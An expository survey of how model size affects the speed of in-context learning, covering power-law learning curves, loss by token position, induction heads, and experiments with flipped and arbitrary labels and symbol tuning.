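# How model size changes the speed of learning from hundreds of in-context examples

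## In-context learning and how its speed is measured

In-context learning is when a language model gets better at a task by using examples in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. For example, someone who wants to sort film reviews into good and bad can give the model a few sorted reviews, followed by an unsorted one for it to classify. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the technique popular in 2020. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) also found in-context learning in two video generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5. Researchers often say that larger models learn faster in context, but this can mean several different things, and each has to be measured differently.

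A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities from the text. Pretraining sets the parameters through many small adjustments that improve the model's predictions on a very large body of text. A model's size is its number of parameters. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses two of Meta's older Llama 2 models, 7B and 13B, which have about 6.5 and 12.7 billion parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers and back.

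The prompt is the text that the model receives before it answers, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. The original Llama 2 models had a window of 4,096 tokens. On a retrieval test, the 7B model scored 0.822 with prompts of that length and zero with prompts twice as long. Further training can extend the window. Montgomery and colleagues used versions with windows of up to 131,072 tokens, which let them run tests with up to 511 examples.

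An in-context example, or shot, is one input together with its answer. This prompt holds two, followed by the question:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of noise and no plot.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment:
```

The prompt contains no instruction, so the model has to infer the task, the permitted answers and the format only from the examples. A few-shot prompt has up to a few dozen examples, while a many-shot prompt has hundreds or thousands.

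A learning curve plots error, or the probability of the right answer, against the number of examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of these curves in ordinary machine learning, defines the curve as an average over many random training sets, because any single set may be far from typical. In-context learning curves need to be averaged over different sets of prompt examples for the same reason. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, reports averages over ten fixed sets of examples at each count from 1 to 32.

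### Accuracy and likelihood

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Negative log-likelihood, a finer measure, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The two can move in opposite directions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace how a multiple-choice test converts one into the other. The test takes the model's probability for each permitted answer, discards the probability given to all other text, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and marks the question correct if the right answer has the highest probability. The result therefore also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers.

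Suppose the right answer to a question is "positive". With two examples, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.10 and "negative" 0.05, with the rest spread over words that are not permitted answers. The question counts as correct because "positive" is the more probable permitted answer. With ten examples, the model has learned the format and gives "positive" 0.40 and "negative" 0.45. The negative log-likelihood of the right answer has improved from 2.3 to 0.9, but the model now gets the question wrong.

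Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters for comparisons across scale. On a benchmark of hard school science questions, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling step, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and converting to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

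A model's probabilities can also keep changing while its accuracy stays the same. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-30B on film-review sentiment. Accuracy rose from 0.607 with no examples to 0.930 with one, and was 0.964 with both four and eight. Calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual rate of success, roughly doubled from 0.083 with no examples to 0.163 with one. It then fell to 0.112 with four examples and 0.080 with eight, even though accuracy was the same at both.

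Right-or-wrong scoring can change the apparent shape of a learning curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, points out that an arbitrary pass mark turns a smooth exponential decline into an S-shaped curve, which makes learning appear to start suddenly. Likelihood is therefore a more sensitive measure of learning speed, but accuracy is closer to what users care about, so it is useful to report both.

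### The power-law learning curve

On many tasks error falls quickly over the first examples and ever more slowly after that. The usual formula for this pattern is a power law:

error(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, starting from one. K is the floor, the error that would remain no matter how many examples the prompt held. C is the offset, the height of the curve above its floor at a single example, since 1 to any power is 1. The exponent α sets how fast error falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the part of the error above the floor by 2^(−α), so an exponent of 0.5 removes about 29% of it per doubling and an exponent of 0.3 about 19%. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line whose steepness is α, and changing C shifts the line up or down.

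Measured exponents can be much smaller than these. Hochlehnert and colleagues had Gemini Omni 1.1 recolour images by a fixed rule and found that the error fell by 5.9% with each doubling of the examples, an exponent of about 0.09. At that rate, halving the error would take roughly 2,700 times as many examples.

Power laws of this kind also appear when language models predict series of numbers. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave LLaMA-13B long series from physical and random processes and compared its predictions with the rules that generated them. For most series, the error fell as a power of the number of steps in the prompt. For two kinds of random walk, it levelled off after about 100 steps, probably because such series keep drifting into new ranges.

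The good fit is weak evidence of what goes on inside the model. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted four formulas to seven models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. One of the formulas treats examples as evidence for updating beliefs. Most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the task. In his model, the same learner produces an exponential curve when all situations are equally common, and a power law when a few are common and many are rare. His model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, which is a large omission when applying it to language models. His result is still a good reason to compare exponents only between models given the same task and the same examples.

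The formula also gives the number of examples that a model needs to reach a chosen error, here called ε. Setting the error equal to ε, subtracting K, dividing by C and solving for n gives

n = (C / (ε − K))^(1/α)

If K = 0, C = 1 and the target error is 0.1, a model with an exponent α of 0.5 needs 10² = 100 examples. With an exponent of 0.3 it needs 10^(3.33), or about 2,150, which is more than twenty times as many. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α). That is a factor of 4 for the exponent of 0.5 and about 10 for the exponent of 0.3, which raises the totals to 400 and about 21,700.

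Those totals have to fit in a context window. At 40 tokens per example, 100 examples nearly fill the original Llama 2 window, 2,150 fit in a 131,072-token window, and 21,700 fit in neither.

The floor matters as much. If K is 0.05 instead of zero, the first case needs 400 examples instead of 100, and if K is 0.1 or more, no number of examples is enough. A fit that wrongly assumes a floor of zero will also tend to understate the exponent, because a smaller exponent also flattens the curve. Viering and Loog therefore advise researchers to allow for a floor and to report every fitted constant and the quality of the fit.

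*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) measures the speed of in-context learning without a formula. It keeps the last 256 tokens of each test sequence fixed, varies the amount of text before them, and compares how much context different models need to reach the same prediction loss.

### Three meanings of "learns faster"

One model may have a lower error than another before either sees any examples. This advantage reflects better knowledge or instruction following rather than learning from examples. The plain power law cannot describe this starting error, because n^(−α) is infinite at n = 0. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore fit their curves from one example upward and show the score without examples separately.

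Arora and colleagues also list a bounded form, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which gives C + K at zero examples and behaves like an ordinary power law once n is much larger than the constant n_c. If two models have the same starting error, floor and exponent, but one has an n_c ten times larger, that model needs ten times as many examples to reach any given error.

A model may instead have a smaller offset, so its curve is lower by the same factor at every example count and it reaches each target error with a fixed fraction of the examples otherwise needed. Or it may have a larger exponent, so its advantage grows with more examples. The table gives the number of examples needed to reach three target errors when K = 0.

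| Curve | Error 0.5 | Error 0.1 | Error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, α = 0.3 | 10 | 2,150 | 21,700 |
| C = 0.5, α = 0.3 | 1 | 210 | 2,150 |
| C = 1, α = 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 400 |

Halving the offset cuts the number of examples needed to about a tenth for every target. Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts it by a factor of 2.5 for the easiest target and more than 50 for the hardest. The last two curves cross at 32 examples, where both have an error of about 0.18. A few-shot test would favour the model with the smaller offset, and a test with hundreds of examples would favour the one with the larger exponent. Viering and Loog use crossing curves like these to argue against summing up a learning curve in one number.

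### Comparing models of different sizes

All three quantities can change with size, so a comparison that reports only one can easily favor the wrong model. The most common shortcut is to report only the gain from adding examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had models sort 200 news articles into four categories and scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. One example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.525 to 0.865 and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.907 to 0.757. The small model looks like a much better learner when judged by gain alone, even though most of its gain was recovery from a very poor start and its best score was below the large model's score with no examples.

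The study is small, with one fixed set of examples at each count, and it shows how fragile such scores can be. The program that extracted the answers at first missed many of the 70B model's correct answers, and fixing it raised that model's score by up to 206%. Even after the fix, the model's score dropped to 0.635 at two examples and recovered to 0.785 at five, a U-shaped curve that no power law describes.

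Measures based on likelihood have the same problem. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an "in-context learning score" as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. If two models follow power laws with the same exponent, this difference is proportional to the coefficient C, so the model with the higher loss at every token also shows the larger improvement.

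The choice of formula can determine in advance whether model size appears to change learning speed. Montgomery and colleagues model performance as a term for training compute multiplied by a term for prompt length, so more compute raises performance by the same factor at every prompt length within the context window. Their formula fits well, with average errors between 0.007 and 0.037 on three kinds of task, but it cannot represent a larger model whose performance follows a differently shaped curve as the prompt grows.

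A model's in-context performance on any task also depends on the mix of tasks in its pretraining, as Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. If two models differ in both size and training data, a difference in their performance may therefore not be due to size alone. Some families hold the data constant, such as Pythia, whose eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same collection. In the Cerebras-GPT family, training used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on far more text. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that a third family, INCITE, had the benchmarks in its training data, which would raise its initial performance without any learning from the prompt. Familiar tasks pose a milder form of the same problem, since examples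 may only prompt the model to do something it can already do. Some experiments therefore reverse the labels or replace them with arbitrary words.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes the learning curve even when model size stays the same. Arora and colleagues found different learning curves for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues found that three assistants built on LLaMA models were more accurate than their base models but less well calibrated. Comparing a small base model with a large assistant therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

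## How much more larger models gain from a longer context

A model usually predicts the later words of a text better than the earlier ones, because it has more preceding text to use. Researchers can measure this improvement on any document, without labelled examples, by recording the loss (the average negative log-likelihood) at each token position. Several studies have found that larger models gain more from a longer context, but one well-known study found that models of very different sizes gain about the same amount. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies start measuring at different points in the text.

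### Early evidence that size helps

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages, with a context of 1,024 tokens. For a model of a given size, the loss on each token fell as a power law in the token's position. Larger models had a lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no context to use, and their loss fell more quickly over the early tokens. Kaplan and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models can detect patterns from less text.

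The loss at a given position also depends on the context length a model is trained on. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on contexts of only eight tokens. Even fairly small ones predicted very early tokens better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts, because they could devote all their capacity to short contexts.

The same paper is better known for a different claim, that larger models are more "sample-efficient" during training. A very large model needed almost 100 times less training data than the smallest one to reach the same loss. This learning came from changes to the weights, so the result doesn't measure how fast either model learns from a prompt.

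*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, claims that larger models make increasingly efficient use of in-context information. On a task that required removing random symbols from a word, larger models' accuracy rose more steeply with the number of examples in the prompt. This result bears more directly on learning from labelled examples than loss on web pages does. But it comes from a single simple task, and an answer counts as correct only if the whole word is right, so a small model could improve a lot before its accuracy rose.

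Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, extended the measurement to much longer texts. They took Llama 2 models of four sizes, from 7B to 70B, and trained each on another 400 billion tokens arranged in long sequences. A power law with a floor fitted the loss of each model:

loss(c) = (a/c)^α + K

Here c is the length of the context in tokens, a is a constant, and α and K are the exponent and the floor as before. Each model has its own a, α and K. For the 70B model, doubling the context multiplies the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, by about 0.7, corresponding to an exponent of about 0.51. Halving the reducible loss would take nearly four times as much context. If the model's loss were 2.0 with a floor of 1.5, doubling the context would lower the loss to 1.85.

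The exponent was larger in larger models, so each doubling of the context cuts their reducible loss by a greater proportion. This is the most direct evidence that size makes the curve steeper, but the models differed in more than size. Xiong and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B models on sequences of 32,768 tokens and the two larger models on sequences half as long, with a lower learning rate. The floor also varies from model to model, and a different estimate of it would change the exponent.

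### A gain that stays the same across sizes

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reached what looks like the opposite result. It used the in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The main comparison covers six models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Each model's loss ended up about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a drop of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, as a geometric average.

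The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers also compared the context's last token, the 8,192nd, with various earlier ones. The gain still varied only slightly between models, and in some of these comparisons the small models gained slightly more than the large ones.

The score also stayed nearly constant through most of training. It was below 0.15 nats at first, rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then levelled off. Induction heads appeared at the same time as the rise. An attention head is a part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, this helps a model complete the name "Dursley" after the name has appeared once. It also makes the model worse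 at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

The models could have the same score and still differ in how well they used context. The larger models had a lower loss at every position, and most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. After that, their loss fell by roughly the same amount as the small models' loss, but from a lower starting point, where further improvements are probably harder to make.

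The score can be misleading. In another of the paper's experiments, on small attention-only models, disabling most of the heads that were not induction heads raised the score. Disabling them made ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens that the context could help predict.

### How both findings can be true

Xiong and colleagues compared proportions, while the in-context learning score is a difference in nats. If a larger model has less reducible loss left by the 50th token, it can remove a greater share of that loss and still improve by the same number of nats as a smaller one.

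As an invented example, suppose a small model's loss at token n is 2.6 · n^(−0.3) + 3.5 and a large model's is 4.1 · n^(−0.5) + 2.0. Both start at a loss of 6.1, but the large model has a steeper exponent and a lower floor.

| Token position | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.80 | 3.30 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 4.30 | 2.58 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 3.90 | 2.18 | 1.7 |
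| 8,192 | 3.67 | 2.05 | 1.6 |

Both models improve by 0.40 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens, so they have the same score. But that improvement removes 50% of the small model's reducible loss and 68% of the large model's. Most of the gap in loss between them opens within the first ten tokens, as it did in the real models that Anthropic researchers measured when they introduced the score. The small model later catches up slightly, towards the end of the context in this example and in the middle in the real models. By the fifth token, the large model's loss is already lower than the small model's at the 500th.

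So the evidence for a steeper curve is compatible with the evidence for a constant gain. It is still unclear why the larger models do so well early on. Kaplan and colleagues attribute it to an ability to extract more from a few words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* suggests that it is partly because larger models know more about the world and so need less information from the text. A model that recognises a recipe from its first line already knows much of what a weaker model has to learn from the rest of the page. Loss by position cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict that loss falls rapidly early on.

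The close match between sizes also remains unexplained. The power law does not require the higher exponent and the smaller remaining loss to cancel out, and they cancel out in the invented curves only because the constants were chosen that way.

### Newer measurements

In *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025) found that predictions late in a text benefit more from scale than early ones. The curve of loss against position became steeper whether they scaled up the number of parameters, the number of training steps, the number of documents per step or the length of the training context.

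This is harder to reconcile with a constant score, because the loss curve itself gets steeper with more parameters. However, Gelada and colleagues' models used power attention, which compresses earlier text into a memory that stays the same size however long the text is, whereas a standard model keeps a separate record of every earlier token. If larger models have larger memories, they can also retain more of a long text, which could by itself make the curve steeper. The test documents were also unusually long, at about 64,000 tokens each.

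An experiment with context length shows that a steeper curve can have an indirect cause. Training on longer sequences made the model better at using context, mainly because it also gave the model more tokens per step. Cutting the long sequences into shorter ones, while keeping the total number of tokens the same, produced nearly all of the improvement.

Montgomery and colleagues measured task performance instead of loss. Their formula is multiplicative, so more training compute increases the gain from any added context. According to their fitted constants, moving from Llama 2 7B to 13B raises performance by about 15% to 18% on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. A 10-point gain from added examples with the 7B model would become about 11.5 to 12 points with the 13B model.

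That result follows partly from the choice of formula, so it is important to check how well the formula predicts other models' scores. Montgomery and colleagues tested it on five models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The predictions for Llama 2 70B were off by at most about 3 points, but Gemma 2 2B scored 26 points higher than predicted on common-sense questions. Each model was tested only at its context limit, so these tests don't check whether the formula correctly predicts how scores change with context length.

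The position paper *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) describes this formula as a restricted scaling law. Qiu expects no single trend in the value of context as models grow. Improvements in how a system selects and presents information should often matter less to a stronger model, but information that no model could have learned in training, such as the current state of a user's files, should keep its value.

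### How many pairs a model can keep track of

Another way to measure how well a model uses context is to count how many separate facts it can hold at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of names, each paired with a one-word task, followed by some distracting text, and then asked for the task paired with one of the names. Capacity is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's success rate with a single pair to chance.

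Across 11 models of up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82. A model twice as large can therefore hold about 1.8 times as many pairs, and a model ten times as large can hold between six and seven times as many. The fit accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity. The models come from only four families. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so the data are also consistent with capacity growing in direct proportion to size.

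The trend is less clear in larger models. Ravulapalli and Chadha also ran a coarser test, which finds the smallest number of pairs, from a fixed list of numbers, at which recall drops below the halfway point. In the Pythia family, the results were 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 as size rose from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so this is one of the better tests of size alone, and it shows almost no growth. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, the result rose from 3 at 0.5B to 10 at 1.5B and at least 24 at 3B, the test's maximum, then fell to 16 at 7B.

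Training methods may therefore matter as much as model size. Across the 29 models in the coarser test, the median score was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones. Post-training made no visible difference. Four versions of OLMo 2 7B, from the base model to the finished assistant, all scored 16.

The task is related to learning from examples with arbitrary labels, since the model has to keep track of which label goes with which input, but it only tests recall. A model that sorts film reviews has to apply what it has seen to a new review, and it could do this well without recalling most of the individual examples.

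### Changing the layers at a given size

Models of about the same size can also differ in how much they gain from context. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of building a model with 36 layers (successive stages of computation). The standard model had all 36 from the start. The grown model began with four and repeatedly copied blocks of layers during training, and each copy then trained separately. The looped model had 28 different layers and ran eight of them twice. It had about 2.45 billion parameters, while the others had about 3 billion. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

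The grown and looped models were worse than the standard model at predicting early tokens, especially the first eight, but improved more as the text went on. The grown model caught up around the 1,000th token and was better from then on. The looped model still had a higher loss than the standard model at the end of the 4,096-token context, even though its improvement alone would suggest that it was better at learning from context.

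Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the result. They saw related effects in smaller experiments with several runs each. In one, models classified images of handwritten characters whose labels changed with every sequence, so they could learn the labels only from the context. A standard model with four layers learned to do this earlier in training than one with twelve, although both eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy.

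### Why running text is only indirect evidence

Loss on ordinary text is a convenient measure because it doesn't depend on the choice of task and, on average, correlates with task performance. But it gives little weight to the labels, which matter most when a model learns from labelled examples. If each example has 40 tokens and only one is the label, the label gets 2.5% of the weight in the average loss. A model could get steadily better at predicting the style and vocabulary of film reviews without getting any better at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

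Ordinary text and labelled examples also arrange information differently. In an article or a novel, names, phrases and subjects recur, and each sentence leads to the next. Labelled examples are usually separate items in an arbitrary order, and they share the rule that connects inputs to answers. A model can often predict the next word in a novel by copying the word that followed a similar phrase earlier, but the same method can give a new review the wrong label.

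There is some evidence that models use different parts for the two kinds of learning. Kapl and colleagues disabled induction heads and, separately, function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. In all three models, disabling induction heads reduced the improvement in loss between early and late tokens more than disabling function-vector heads did, while disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more. The separation is only partial, since disabling induction heads also hurt few-shot performance.

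The two measures can rank the same models differently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grown model's lead over the standard model grew to about 7 percentage points as the number of examples increased to eight. The looped model also started ahead, but its lead almost disappeared by eight examples, even though it had improved more than the standard model over the course of ordinary text.

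## When examples override what a model learned in pretraining

A model that sorts film reviews correctly after a few examples may have learned very little from them, because the labels "positive" and "negative" already reveal the task. A model's prior is the set of predictions it would make without any examples. Reversed labels make the prior wrong and arbitrary labels make it uninformative, so testing with them shows how much the model learns from the examples.

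### Flipped and unrelated labels

| Review in the prompt | Normal label | Flipped label | Unrelated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a superb cast. | positive | negative | foo |
| Two hours of noise and no plot. | negative | positive | bar |

With unrelated labels, a model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. With flipped labels, it also has to override the labels' usual meanings.

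Most flipped-label experiments score answers against the original labels, so a model that is right 90% of the time with normal labels would score 10% if it followed flipped examples perfectly. Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so accuracy clearly below 50% shows that the model is following the examples over what it learned in pretraining.

Accuracy close to 50% is harder to interpret because the model may be guessing, giving the same label every time, or following its prior on half the questions and the examples on the other half. The test also requires a model that can do the task with normal labels, because one that cannot tell praise from criticism will score about 50% however the examples are labelled.

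Unrelated labels make models of different sizes easier to compare. Before the first example, no model can know whether "foo" means positive or negative, so they all start at chance accuracy, whereas larger models usually start higher. A larger model may still understand the reviews better, which makes the rule easier to find.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on five model families. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3, Codex and the instruction-following InstructGPT models. The other two were Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with instruction tuning (further training on many tasks phrased as instructions). The tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt normally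 had 16 examples per class, for a total of 32 in a task with two labels, and each dataset supplied 100 test items.

In the flipped-label test, the researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels, from none to all. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. If the model had followed the flipped labels as well as it followed the normal ones, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%, so it fell about 84% of that distance. The average covers about 600 answers, and a sampling error of a few points is too small to explain the drop. The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat, often above 50% even with every label flipped.

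Replacing the labels with "Foo" and "Bar" also hurt small models more than large ones. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, with eight examples per class, PaLM 8B and 62B scored near chance, while PaLM 540B did much better. On the same task, the largest Codex model scored above 80% and the two smaller ones scored near chance. On easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews, even small models beat chance with few examples.

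Wei and colleagues then varied the number of examples with unrelated labels, up to 32 per class where the context window allowed. In all three families they tested this way, the larger models gained more from the added examples. This is better evidence of faster learning than most few-shot comparisons provide, because the models start at about the same accuracy. But we can't tell whether the larger models have a smaller offset or a larger exponent, because accuracy was measured at only a handful of example counts.

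A model can learn arbitrary labels from the examples in a prompt and still fail to learn labels that contradict their usual meaning. When film reviews were labeled "Foo" and "Bar", text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, classified 94% of them correctly. When the examples had flipped labels, with positive reviews marked negative and vice versa, its accuracy in following them was 74 percentage points lower.

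### How much of the difference is due to size

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. Several of their own results make that conclusion less secure.

OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed the models grew larger in the order of their names. The most striking result, the fall to 22.5%, therefore comes from a model of unknown size. Models in these families may also have differed in training data and methods.

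The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, probably had 175 billion parameters, yet it did not override its prior. With all the labels flipped, its accuracy fell only to about 50%. Wei and colleagues classed it as a "small" model because it behaved like the smaller ones. This makes the argument partly circular, since models should be classed by size before anyone sees their test results. A more ordinary explanation for some of davinci's results is that it did no better than guessing on two of the tasks even with normal labels, so it had no accurate predictions to flip.

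PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three models had the same training data and procedure. The larger PaLM models followed flipped labels more, and the lowest average accuracy was 31%, but the trend was weaker than in InstructGPT.

The effect of flipped labels also depends on the task. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, flipped labels lowered the accuracy of every model, including the smallest. Wei and colleagues could not explain why. Perhaps models have weaker expectations about the labels "subjective" and "objective" than about "positive" and "negative", and so have less to override.

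Another experiment used numbers instead of language. Each example was a list of random whole numbers with one of two labels, and a hidden linear formula determined the correct label. On lists of 16 numbers, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, while the smaller ones beat it by at most 9. Size made little difference among the three PaLM models, which could all do the task with lists of up to eight numbers, the longest that fit in their context window. Larger models in the same family are therefore not always better at learning a new rule from examples.

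*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the flipped-label experiment on a larger scale, with 16 examples per prompt, 1,000 test prompts per dataset and five runs per evaluation. Larger models again followed the flipped labels more, among both base and chat models. The paper also proposes a theory for why larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels.

### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

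Size does not seem to be the main factor, because further training of the same model makes a large difference. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below the level of guessing, whereas PaLM's fell to 31%. With unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM 8B was 9.6 points more accurate than PaLM 8B on average and almost matched PaLM 62B. Instruction tuning had made the model better at learning new labels but less likely to override the usual meaning of familiar ones.

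This is not true of all instruction tuning. The InstructGPT model that flipped its answers most readily, text-davinci-002, had also been trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 to isolate the effect of this training, because they could not tell whether the two families shared the same base models.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a way to reverse the loss. They trained Flan-PaLM models further on prompts from 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. A model can do well in this training only by learning from the examples. None of the training prompts had flipped labels.

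The researchers then tested the models on new datasets with four examples per class. They flipped the labels in both the examples and the answer key, so a higher score means the model followed the flipped labels more often. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8B model, 33.7 for the 62B model and 34.0 for the 540B model. These gains brought the models level with or slightly above the original PaLM models.

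The gains are large partly because the instruction-tuned models started far below 50% accuracy. After symbol tuning, the models still did not follow flipped labels reliably. Their average accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, although they did much better than guessing on some datasets, including the one with subjective and objective sentences.

Symbol tuning also shows how much training can change a model's accuracy without changing its size. The table gives average accuracy on 11 tasks when the prompt includes an instruction but the labels are unrelated to the task. Guessing would give 42.4%.

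| Model | Before symbol tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 70.7% | 80.0% |

The tuned 8B model slightly outperformed the untuned 62B model, and the tuned 62B model slightly outperformed the untuned 540B model. On this test, a short period of training improved performance about as much as making the model eight or nine times larger. Larger models still did better than smaller ones after tuning. Tuning the 8B model took roughly an hour on 64 of Google's chips, but it made the model 6 to 7 points less accurate on tasks with normal labels.

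### A study of small models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, November 2025) argues that small models cannot flip their labels at all. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, with one, two, four or eight examples in the prompt. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task.

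The override rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the flipped examples perfectly, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. A positive review, for example, has the true label "positive" and the flipped label "negative", and one answer cannot be both. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the procedure changes every label to a different one.

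A more useful figure is the share of answers that match the flipped labels, which for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight examples was 51.6% on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. Krishna Kumar reports no margin of error for either figure. Distinguishing 51.6% from 50% at the usual standard of significance would take about 3,750 independent test reviews, so the figure is weak evidence that the model followed the examples more often than not. The flipped examples still changed the model's behaviour substantially, reducing the share of reviews it labelled correctly from more than 90% with no examples to about half.

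Other results in the study contradict its conclusion. The table shows accuracy on the shorter film reviews, scored with the normal answer key.

| Model | No examples | 8 normal examples | 8 flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
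| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 93.1% | 63.0% |

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell well below 50%, so it partly overrode its prior. It also followed the flipped labels more than the instruction-tuned version did, as with PaLM in the 2023 experiments. Mistral 7B Instruct dropped even further on the longer film reviews, from 93.4% with no examples to 37.0% with eight flipped ones.

The effect of flipped examples didn't change steadily with size across the three Gemma models. Compared with normal examples, flipped ones lowered accuracy by 17 points at 1B, 9 points at 4B and 30 points at 12B.

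Eight examples are also too few to show how far accuracy would fall. The accuracy of Gemma 3 12B was 90.1% with one flipped example, 85.0% with two, 73.0% with four and 63.0% with eight, so it was still falling quickly when the test ended. Every prompt also opened with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which worked against the flipped examples. The results show that small models resist flipped labels in short prompts, but they might still learn them from longer ones.

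### When following the examples corrects an error

Overriding a prior produces false answers in the flipped-label test, but it can also correct mistakes. A model that reads images may answer that a peacock has two legs because peacocks usually do, even when the picture shows three. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tests whether examples can make a model rely on the picture instead.

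Its main test uses 650 ordinary images and 510 counterfactual ones, in which an image generator has changed something so that the usual answer is wrong. The five tasks are counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, identifying the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and describing where one object is relative to another. The prompts contain up to 32 examples, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. Wherever possible, they mix ordinary and counterfactual images and give each answer equally often, so that a model cannot improve just by favouring a common answer.

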